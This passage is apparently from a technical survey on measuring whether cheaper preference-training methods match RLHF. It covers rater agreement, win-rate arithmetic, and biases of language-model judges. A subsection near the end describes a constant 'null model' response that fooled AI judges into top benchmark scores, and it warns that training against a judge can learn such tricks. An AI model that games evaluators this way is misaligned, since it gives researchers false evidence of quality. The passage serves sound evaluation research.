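$$a\,w + (1-a)(1-w) = \tfrac12 + (2a-1)\left(w-\tfrac12\right)$$

If two raters each independently pick the better response with probability $a$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which gives $2a-1 = \sqrt{2A-1}$. At 73% agreement, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 56.8%, and at 65% agreement it is measured as 55.5%. Noisy raters can therefore make unequal methods look equal. Asking several people about each pair partly corrects this. In the summarisation study, the majority choice of three workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single worker.

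Papers report agreement on different scales, so their figures are hard to compare. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) leaves out ties. Zhou and colleagues give half a point when one rater calls a tie and the other doesn't. Fleiss' kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so guessing scores 0. Kendall's W measures how closely several rankings match on a scale from 0 to 1, but three raters who rank at random still average 0.33. The last column below converts all of them to one scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The conversion assumes that ties made up about 22% of LIMA ratings and that Lee and colleagues calculated W for each prompt.

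| Study | Measure | Reported | By guessing | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | same choice, no ties | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | same choice, no ties | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Zhou and colleagues | half credit for one tie | 78–82% | 52% | 0.54–0.62 |
| *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* | Fleiss' kappa | 0.525 | 0 | 0.53 |
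| Lee and colleagues | Kendall's W | 0.6–0.7 | 0.33 | 0.40–0.55 |

The raw numbers range from 0.525 to 82%, but in every study agreement between raters was roughly halfway between guessing and perfect. The LIMA figures come from only 50 examples, so the differences among them (82% between crowd workers, 78% between the researchers) could easily be due to chance.

### RLAIF against RLHF

Lee and colleagues tested whether a language model's preference labels can replace people's. They took existing pairs of responses for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The RLHF reward models learned from the original human labels, while the RLAIF reward models learned from labels that PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, gave to the same pairs. Both methods then used the same reinforcement learning, starting from the same SFT model. This design isolates the source of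 the labels much better than most comparisons of methods do. One small difference remained on summaries, where the two reward models started from different checkpoints because each was more accurate that way.

Raters ranked the responses to each prompt from best to worst, and the researchers converted these rankings into win rates. The adjusted columns give the win rates that a regression predicts for responses of equal length.

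| Comparison | Summaries | Adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The 50% win rate between RLAIF and RLHF is useful evidence only because both methods also beat the SFT model. Without those wins, it would be possible that neither method improved anything, or that the raters were unable to notice an improvement. Lee and colleagues found the first problem on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, where neither method meaningfully improved on the SFT model after they corrected for length. A tie there would have been worthless as evidence that RLAIF matches RLHF.

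Length explains much of RLAIF's success on summaries. The RLAIF and RLHF summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, while the SFT summaries averaged 132. After adjusting for length, RLAIF's win rate against the SFT model falls from 71% to 59%. Its win rate against RLHF changes less, falling to 47%, slightly below the headline figure. Lee and colleagues call the adjustment imperfect because it depends on how well the regression captures the effect of length on preference.

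For harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately as harmless or harmful, because many pairs were equally safe. RLAIF's responses were harmless 88% of the time, RLHF's 76% and the SFT model's 64%. This is the one clear difference between RLAIF and RLHF in the study, and a win rate would have made it look smaller. If raters had compared pairs and guessed whenever both responses were equally safe, RLAIF would have beaten RLHF only 56% of the time. That is 6 points above an even split, half the 12-point difference in harmless rates.

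The human evaluation covered about 2,000 prompts with several responses each. Three raters judged each set of responses, producing about 18,000 ratings. These totals include the study's side experiments, so each win rate in the table is based on only part of the data. "Equally preferred" here means that the win rate did not differ significantly from 50%, which does not show that any difference is small.

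The agreement figure does little to explain the tie either. Suppose all three raters always ranked the SFT response last and chose at random between RLAIF and RLHF. Kendall's W would then average 0.83, higher than the 0.6 to 0.7 that Lee and colleagues reported. Their raters could therefore have agreed mainly about the SFT model and had no reliable preference between RLAIF and RLHF. We would expect this if the two methods were equally good, but also if they differed in ways that raters could not easily see. Lee and colleagues did notice some invented details in RLHF summaries and some clumsy sentences in RLAIF ones, though a follow-up on 70 examples found no significant difference.

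The tie may depend on how strong the RLHF model was. Both policies used PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and the researchers trained them with REINFORCE instead of PPO, though their version kept a value network. The reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices better than the one trained on AI labels, by 79% to 74% on summaries and 76% to 68% on helpful dialogue, yet the resulting policies tied. Extra accuracy of this size may not matter. Or the reinforcement learning may have optimized the policies too lightly to benefit from it, in which case a stronger run might have shown a difference between the two methods.

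The choice of checkpoints might also have favoured RLAIF. For each policy, the researchers took four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model estimate how often each beat the SFT model, and read a dozen responses themselves. If that language model rated responses similarly to the one that produced the labels, its estimates could have helped the researchers pick better checkpoints for RLAIF than for RLHF.

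RLAIF saves money only on labelling. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Their results are good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for a small model on these tasks, but they don't show that RLAIF matches the best RLHF a large developer could run.

### "Equivalent or preferred"

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Crowd workers compared its responses with those of five other models on 300 test prompts. According to the abstract, LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, to Bard's in 58%, and to those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

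These percentages add LIMA's ties to its wins. The full results look different:

| Opponent | LIMA wins | Ties | LIMA loses | Equivalent or preferred | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 63.5% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 54.5% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 45.5% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 30.5% |

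The 43% against GPT-4 means that LIMA lost 57% of the comparisons and won 18%. The 58% against Bard is easier to misread, because LIMA scored above 50% while losing more often than it won. By the same count, Bard's responses were equivalent or preferred to LIMA's in 67% of cases. Both models can score above 50% because each gets full credit for every tie. A model with 5 wins, 60 ties and 35 losses would score 65%, the same as LIMA against DaVinci003, despite losing 35 of the 40 comparisons that had a winner.

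Zhou and colleagues published the full breakdown and reported that people usually preferred GPT-4, Claude and Bard to LIMA. They claimed that so little training data produced a surprisingly competitive model, and the results support that. But the comparison can't show that 1,000 examples match RLHF, because the opponents from other companies used different pretrained models and different data. Differences in the pretrained models might explain both LIMA's win over DaVinci003 and its loss to GPT-4. Only Alpaca 65B started from the same LLaMA model as LIMA, and it had no preference training either. The only controlled result in the table is therefore that training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples beat training on Alpaca's 52,000.

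### The argument that only win rates count

These studies treat the win rate as the natural measure, and Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, offer a proof that it is the only proper one for preference data. They require a score to have two properties. Preference-consistency means that, when there is only one prompt and each model has only one possible response, the score rises with the probability that raters prefer the model's response to its opponent's. Prevalence-consistency means that the score weights each case by how often it occurs. If a model gives one response 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, its score must be 0.3 times the first response's score plus 0.7 times the second's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and opponents.

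Any real evaluation is a mixture of single cases, so these two properties determine the whole formula. For a policy $\pi$ and an opponent $\pi_0$, the score must be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\Big[h\big(P(y \text{ preferred to } y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $h$ is some strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

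The proof rules out some popular measures, including ranking accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which a policy favours the response that people chose. In the three-response example from the DPO dispute, the policy that usually gives the unlabelled response would have a ranking accuracy of 100%, but its win rate would depend mostly on that response. Zhang and Ranganath show a similar fault in the DPO loss, which can improve while the win rate falls, so they recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

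However, the choice of $h$ can change which model ranks higher. Suppose raters prefer model A to the opponent with probability 0.99 on one prompt and 0.30 on another, and prefer model B with probabilities 0.70 and 0.65. B has the higher ordinary win rate, 67.5% to 64.5%. But if $h$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, A leads with an average of 1.87 to B's 0.73. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the model's average reward minus the opponent's. A reward score and a win rate can thus rank two models differently even if the reward model is perfect, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either measure.

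The theorem also covers only scores based entirely on preference data. It doesn't cover the harmless rate in the RLAIF study, which records whether both responses to a prompt were harmful, whereas a comparison would treat that case as a draw.

More importantly, the theorem assumes that the raters, prompts and opponent are fixed. A win rate depends on all three, so a tie can disappear when any of them changes.

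The probability in the formula is an average over people. Model A's win rate is 60% if 60% of people prefer it on every prompt, and also if everyone prefers it on 60% of prompts. With a majority vote of a large panel, A would win almost every prompt in the first case but only 60% of them in the second. Similarly, a 50% win rate can mean that people have no preference or that two groups have opposite preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that the types of people in a mixed group cannot be identified from pairwise choices, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

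Even experts often disagree about which response is better. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons that two crowd workers and two experts had each judged, and the experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them. An arbitrary rule for breaking such splits can substantially change how models rank. One rule that favoured the response labelled A reduced the rank correlation between two orderings of six models to 0.467, which means the orderings disagreed about 4 of the 15 pairs of models. The mirror-image rule did not cause a similar drop. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing each rater's individual choices, but few public datasets include them. Asking raters the same question more than once would also help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes treating inconsistent answers as a warning sign that a person may have no real preference.

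A win rate depends on the mix of test prompts. Suppose a cheaper method wins 55% of comparisons on casual chat and 35% on coding. It scores 50% overall if three quarters of the prompts are chat, but 45% if half are. A claim that it matches full RLHF should therefore use the mix the model will face. A test can also leave out a kind of use entirely. LIMA's test consisted of single questions, so its win rates could not show how well the model handled longer conversations. When Zhou and colleagues held ten such conversations with the model, it stopped following instructions within three exchanges in six of them. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%.

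**Opponents.** People's preferences can form a cycle, and *ELSPR* (2025) gives an example with three responses. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C for rigor, C, A, B for vividness, and B, C, A for richness of detail. A judge who prefers whichever response is better on two of the three qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Anyone who tested A and B only against C would conclude that B was better, although A beats B directly.

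Even without cycles, comparing two policies only through a shared opponent can hide a difference between them. In a side experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two RLAIF policies, one on labels from a simple prompt and one on labels from a more detailed prompt. The policies beat the SFT model 63% and 67% of the time, but raters who compared them directly preferred the detailed-prompt policy 59% of the time. In the main experiment, a policy trained with the same detailed prompt had beaten the SFT model 71% of the time. That is four points higher than in the side experiment, as large as the gap between the two policies' win rates. Similar win rates over an SFT model are therefore weak evidence that a cheaper method matches RLHF, and researchers should compare it with the RLHF model directly.

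## Using a language model as the judge

Comparing two models can take thousands of human judgments, and researchers who also want to compare dozens of checkpoints can rarely pay for them all. Many researchers therefore use a language model to judge which response is better. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) reports a model judge that makes a thousand comparisons for $0.25, less than the RLAIF study's estimated cost of one human label. Both human and model judges make mistakes, but a single model tends to repeat the same ones. If those mistakes favour one method's writing style, testing more prompts will not remove the error.

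### How a model judge works

The researcher fills in a template with the user's prompt, the two responses and an instruction that says what "better" means. The judge then gives either a verdict (A, B or tie) or a score for each response. JudgeArena, open-source software that runs several benchmarks with any judge the user chooses, asks for two scores from 0 to 10 by default. It converts them into a probability that response B wins:

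$$P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_B - s_A)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 57%, and a lead of nine points gives 94%. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts.

Converting scores this way can reverse a result. Suppose a cheaper method scores 8 against 7 on 60% of prompts and 5 against 9 on the rest. Its win rate is 60% if every comparison counts as a whole win or loss, but 44% if the probabilities are averaged, because it loses by more than it wins by. Two papers could therefore use the same judge and responses but report different winners.

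Users can also ask the judge to explain itself before scoring and run each pair in both orders. JudgeArena saves all these settings, along with a digital fingerprint of the judge's prompt, so readers can check whether two results used the same wording. Closed models are a further problem because their owners can change or withdraw them. Lushtaku and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which several benchmarks use as a judge and which OpenAI is retiring.

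The last step is to validate the judge on human labels. Lushtaku and colleagues did this with votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on the 20 models with the most comparisons. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their general-purpose judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, a kappa of 0.17 would mean agreeing with the human vote on 58.5% of pairs. The researchers reached only 0.2 when they labelled 200 prompts themselves. Many of the models were close in quality, which lowers agreement among people too.

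Averaging over many prompts helps, but not enough to settle a close comparison. Lushtaku and colleagues used their judge to estimate each model's Elo rating, where the gap between two ratings predicts the win rate. The estimates differed from the ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. A 54-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 58%, so errors of that size could create or hide a meaningful difference between models.

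### What AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare

Papers on cheaper methods often report results on two ready-made benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both, a judge compares the tested model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | an early GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
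| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

AlpacaEval calculates a win rate from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two possible verdicts, then adjusts it for response length. In Arena-Hard, the judge writes its own answer to the prompt, then chooses one of five verdicts.

Neither benchmark compares a cheaper method with RLHF directly, so both have the shared-opponent problem seen in the RLAIF study. A strong opponent can also hide the difference between two weaker models, because both lose almost every comparison. When Lushtaku and colleagues tested small open models, SmolLM3-3B won 28% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and Apertus-8B won 9%. On Arena-Hard v2.0, the same models won 4% and 2%, which could make them look about equally good.

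*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, reported 98.6% agreement with the human rankings on Chatbot Arena at a cost of $20 per evaluation. This is good evidence that the benchmark can sort models of widely different quality, but not that it can separate two nearly equal models. Among the 20 strong models in the JudgeArena validation, the rank correlation between the general-purpose judges and people was only 0.67 to 0.78, with wide confidence intervals (for one judge, the 95% interval ran from 0.28 to 0.87).

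### How the judge's prompt changed the winner

Rafailov and colleagues tested their GPT-4 judge against people on the Reddit summaries from the DPO experiments. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical fields, each compared 25 pairs. The researchers had GPT-4 judge summaries from the same comparisons with two prompts. In the simple prompt, they asked which summary better covered the most important points. In the concise prompt, they added that a good summary leaves out irrelevant details and is "both precise and concise". Every comparison included a summary from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting.

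| | DPO, temperature 0.25 | SFT, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Simple prompt agrees with people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Concise prompt agrees with people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| People agree with each other | 65% | not measured | 87% |

Changing only the judge's instructions changed the winner, from PPO with the simple prompt to DPO with the concise prompt. The margins are small, and the DPO comparison used about 150 pairs, which gives a win rate a random error of about 4 points (one standard deviation). Even so, a paper that reported only one of these results would have given readers the opposite impression from one that reported only the other.

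The simple prompt agreed with people slightly more often, yet its win rate was much further from theirs. This is possible because agreement depends on how many mistakes the judge makes, while the win rate depends on whether the mistakes cancel out. Let $b$ be the share of comparisons in which people chose DPO and GPT-4 chose PPO, and let $c$ be the share with the opposite disagreement. Then

$$b + c = 1 - \text{agreement}, \qquad b - c = \text{people's win rate} - \text{judge's win rate}$$

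For the simple prompt, $b+c$ is 30% and $b-c$ is 11%, so $b$ is 20.5% and $c$ is 9.5%. GPT-4 therefore wrongly favoured PPO about twice as often as it wrongly favoured DPO. For the concise prompt, $b$ is 18.5% and $c$ is 14.5%, so GPT-4 made more mistakes in total, but they came closer to cancelling out. With 70% agreement and a human win rate of 58%, the judge's win rate could be anything from 28% to 88%.

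Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for people because it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. The calculation shows that this isn't enough, because random disagreement between people only pulls a win rate towards 50%, while a judge with a consistent bias can make the worse method win. High agreement can also be easy to achieve. In the last column, people preferred PPO at temperature 0 in 83% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them 83% of the time, compared with 85% to 86% for GPT-4.

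The paper used the concise prompt for its main summarisation results because, with the simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. The human data support that choice, since the concise prompt brought GPT-4 closer to the volunteers' win rate even though the volunteers had answered the simple question. Without the volunteers, the researchers would have had little reason to suspect this. The concise prompt was much less accurate for the SFT model, which won 43% of comparisons according to people and 32% according to GPT-4. A prompt that works for one pair of methods may therefore fail for another.

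The human study covered only summaries, and the dialogue results relied on GPT-4 alone. In one of the paper's own examples, a user asked for 7 plus 2. The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an "arithmetic-prefix method", while the reference response was "11". GPT-4 wrongly chose the reference and described it as direct and accurate.

### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favours a response because of where it appears. Researchers can detect this by showing the judge the same pair in both orders. If it picks the same position both times, it has preferred a different response each time. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran this test on three judges with a dataset of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position in both orders for 794 pairs and the first position in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a far smaller bias, picking the second position both times for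 68 pairs and the first for 38.

The direction of position bias can vary even for a single model. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini chose the second response in 91% of the cases where it favoured the same position twice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Researchers therefore can't use a judge's bias measured in one paper to correct the results of another.

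*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges by showing them every pair of responses in both orders and calculating how far the first response's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models generally did better, but models from the same family could differ greatly, with Gemini 2.5 Flash showing a gap of 12.5 points. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. That test used pairs of identical responses and allowed ties, so a judge could easily declare a tie. It gives little information about how a judge behaves when two responses are different but similarly good, as is usual when two methods nearly match.

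Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the advantage of position, but position bias still makes unequal methods look more alike. Suppose a judge always picks the second response on 40% of pairs, regardless of quality, and judges the other 60% correctly. Suppose also that the better method gives the better response in 60% of the pairs in each group. After averaging, each method gets half the credit on the first group, so the better method's measured win rate is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 56\%$. Papers should report how often the two orders gave different answers.

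Choosing a random order for each pair, as Rafailov and colleagues did, has the same average effect as judging every pair in both orders and needs half as many judgements, but it adds noise. Lushtaku and colleagues used only one fixed order in their study of small open models. If their judge favoured one position, every model's win rate against the benchmark opponent would have shifted in the same direction.

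### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour responses that it wrote itself. It is hard to measure, because a good model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing different judges' opinions of the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without seeing who wrote them. For an answer by model $j$, the bias is

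$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j} r_k - r_j$$

where $r_k$ is the rank that judge $k$ gave the answer and rank 1 is best. A positive value means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other seven judges did on average.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5's bias was below average, at 0.97, but close to the maximum possible for it. Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, which implies an average rank of 1.04. The other judges must then have given those answers an average rank of about 2.0, so Opus's bias could have been only about 1.0 even if it had always ranked itself first. The measure therefore detects self-preference well but is less reliable for comparing its strength between strong and weak models.

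Scores and rankings can also give opposite impressions of a judge's bias. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. From the scores alone, Terra would have appeared biased against itself. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so their study shows that judges disagree systematically about their own answers but not which judges are right.

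In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), self-preference decided which model came first. Nine models carried out 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI service, and three judges scored the results from 0 to 10. Two of the judges were among the nine models. The table shows the scores of the top two models.

| Judge | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
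| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Average | 8.04 | 7.62 |

Sol scored its own work slightly lower than the other judges did, but it won because it scored its rival much lower than they did. Brueckner and colleagues calculated how much more each judge favored its own work over the other models' work than the remaining judges did. The difference was 0.83 points for Sol and a negligible 0.11 for Grok 4.5. No human scored any of the work, so Sol's low scores for its rival may reflect real faults that the other judges missed, but the outcome still depended on a judge that was also competing.

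Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the earlier evidence for self-preference measured something else. Studies had often counted how frequently a judge chose its own answer when that answer was worse. But a model that answers a question badly may also judge it badly, and it would then choose many wrong answers, whichever model wrote them. As a control, the researchers replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer and checked whether the judge chose it just as often.

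On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning on average, only 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B slightly favoured the other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method measured, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. The remaining bias was larger on tasks such as following instructions than on maths and coding.

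These findings don't rule out the bias in the medical study. Ansari and colleagues compared several judges' scores for the same answer, so general difficulty in judging would not by itself make each model favour its own work. But their measure would count shared mistakes as self-preference. A model that is wrong about a drug dose may write the wrong dose and later reward it. Roytburg and colleagues would not call this self-preference if the judge rewarded the same mistake from another model. The distinction matters for explaining the bias, but under either definition, mistakes that the judge shares with one of the two models distort the win rate.

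### Preference leakage

When researchers compare a cheaper method with RLHF, the judge is usually separate from the two models being compared. It may still have helped train one of them, by labelling pairs for RLAIF or by supplying text or ratings for a dataset such as UltraFeedback. If the judge comes from the same family as the model that supplied the data, it may favour the method trained on that data.

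*Preference Leakage* (2025) tested student models trained on data from models related to the judge, and found that each judge favoured its related student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and harder to detect on subjective questions. This is a serious concern for research on cheaper methods, which often tests small models on open-ended prompts.

Even a small bias of this kind can make the cheaper method appear to match RLHF when it doesn't. Suppose people prefer the cheaper method's responses 45% of the time, and the judge agrees with them except that it wrongly gives the cheaper method one in eleven of the comparisons it should lose. The measured win rate is then $45\% + 55\%/11 = 50\%$. If the RLHF model also learned from models in the judge's family, the two advantages may partly cancel. The risk is therefore greatest when comparing a method that used AI-generated data with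 an RLHF model that used only human data.

Hiding the models' names is unlikely to prevent leakage. The medical study hid the names, and revealing them on 200 questions slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges were probably responding to the content or style of the answers. *K-Bench* also hints that judges favor models from their own family. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its smaller relative GPT-5.6 Luna second, while both other judges ranked it fourth, though Sol may have ranked it higher for reasons unrelated to family.

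A better check is to repeat the evaluation with a judge from an unrelated model family and see whether the win rate changes. Human raters avoid the problem. Lee and colleagues used them, so preference leakage can't directly explain the 50% win rate they found between RLAIF and RLHF.

### Which corrections helped

Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges, mainly by how often the judge chose the correct label. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions, the correct label was a person's choice. On LLMBar, it was the response that was clearly better, and the other response was written to look attractive. The most successful approach on MT-Bench combined a list of criteria with step-by-step reasoning, presented the responses in both orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

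| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |

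The combined approach helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on MT-Bench, and both gains remained significant after correction for the study's 20 statistical comparisons. It made almost no difference to GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for reasoning first was the safest single change, since it never lowered accuracy on either benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined approach agreed with people more often than any other configuration, at about $0.001 per judgment.

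Judging each pair in both orders reduced accuracy on LLMBar for every judge, and Soumik advises against it for tests of this kind. But the loss may come mostly from the scoring rule. LLMBar has no true ties, so every disagreement between the two orders counted as a mistake. With one order, the judge would have been right on about half of those pairs by chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 11.1 points, as we would expect if its two orders disagreed on about 22% of pairs. A win rate that gives half credit for ties would avoid this loss, so researchers comparing two methods still have good reason to use both orders.

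These results are about agreement with the correct label, and the DPO study showed that better agreement doesn't guarantee a more accurate win rate. Soumik also found that formatting affected most judges much more than position did. Formatting and length each need their own correction.

Self-preference is harder to reduce by changing the prompt. When Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria on 100 questions, the average bias stayed about the same, at 1.26 places. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models. Using a panel of judges helps only if the related ones can't decide the result. In *K-Bench*, two of the three judges preferred Claude Opus 5, but the third scored it so low that it lost on average score. Brueckner and colleagues recommend leaving the tested models off the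 panel or adding enough neutral judges to outweigh them. In a comparison with RLHF, the same rule should cover any model that supplied labels or training text to either method. Researchers can also use a small set of human labels to correct the judge's win rate statistically.

### A winning response that ignores the question

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested judges with "null models", which give the same response to every prompt. The researchers designed a response that exploited the judge but had nothing to do with any of the questions. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard, both good enough for a top place at the time. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

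No one would submit such a response in an honest comparison of training methods, and a person who read a few examples would reject it. But the result shows that a method can get a very high win rate from a model judge without producing any useful responses, even after correction for length. This matters particularly for methods that train on a judge's preferences and are then evaluated by that judge, because training could find weaker versions of the same trick without anyone intending it. Researchers should therefore have people read a sample of the winning responses, especially when a cheaper method scores much higher than expected.

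## Correcting for length and style

Preference training usually makes models write longer responses, and some methods add more length than others. Because judges tend to favor long responses, a win rate between a cheaper method and full RLHF partly measures which model writes more. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect, but they also have to decide whether the added length makes the responses better.

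### How much of RLHF's gain is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human choices between long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between dialogue responses (RLCD). In one experiment they threw away the reward model and had PPO maximise a score that depended only on length:

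$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The score peaks when a response reaches the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A simpler method, used for comparison, drew eight responses from the SFT model and kept the longest. A panel of OpenAI models then judged each method's responses against the SFT model's.

| Method | WebGPT tokens | Win rate | Stack tokens | Win rate | RLCD tokens | Win rate |
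|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 100 | 50% | 203 | 50% | 59 | 50% |
| DPO | 164 | – | 248 | – | 68 | – |
| PPO, learned reward | 230 | 58% | 257 | 58% | 94 | 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118 | 56% | 252 | 59% | 98 | 64% |
| Longest of eight | 141 | 48% | 249 | 57% | 117 | 52% |

The length-only reward came within two points of the learned reward on every dataset. With 500 prompts per test, a gap of that size could easily be chance. A win over the SFT model is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has learned anything about quality. PPO also lengthened responses more than DPO did on all three datasets, so a direct comparison on WebGPT would have been between 230-token PPO responses and 164-token DPO responses.

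Still, length alone did not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the length-only policy did better with an average of 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by steering PPO away from repetitive padding and towards more descriptive text. On Stack, they also trained a reward model on pairs balanced for length. PPO with this reward model averaged 148 tokens per response, fewer than the SFT model, and won 57% of comparisons against standard PPO.

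To measure how much of PPO's reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into 20-token bands and compared PPO with SFT inside each band. Within the bands, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the two models' lengths barely overlapped. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer, and the figure was then 15%.

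The preference data favored longer responses much less strongly. Always choosing the longer response would have matched the labels 56% to 63% of the time, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise finds chosen responses only slightly longer on average. The reward models exaggerated this preference, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between score and length among responses to the same prompt. A reward model trained for harmlessness was an exception. It gave shorter responses somewhat higher scores, and PPO with that model did not lengthen responses, perhaps because a brief refusal is often the safest answer.

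### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate corrected for length, which Lee and colleagues also attempted in the RLAIF study. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$ had written equally long responses. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

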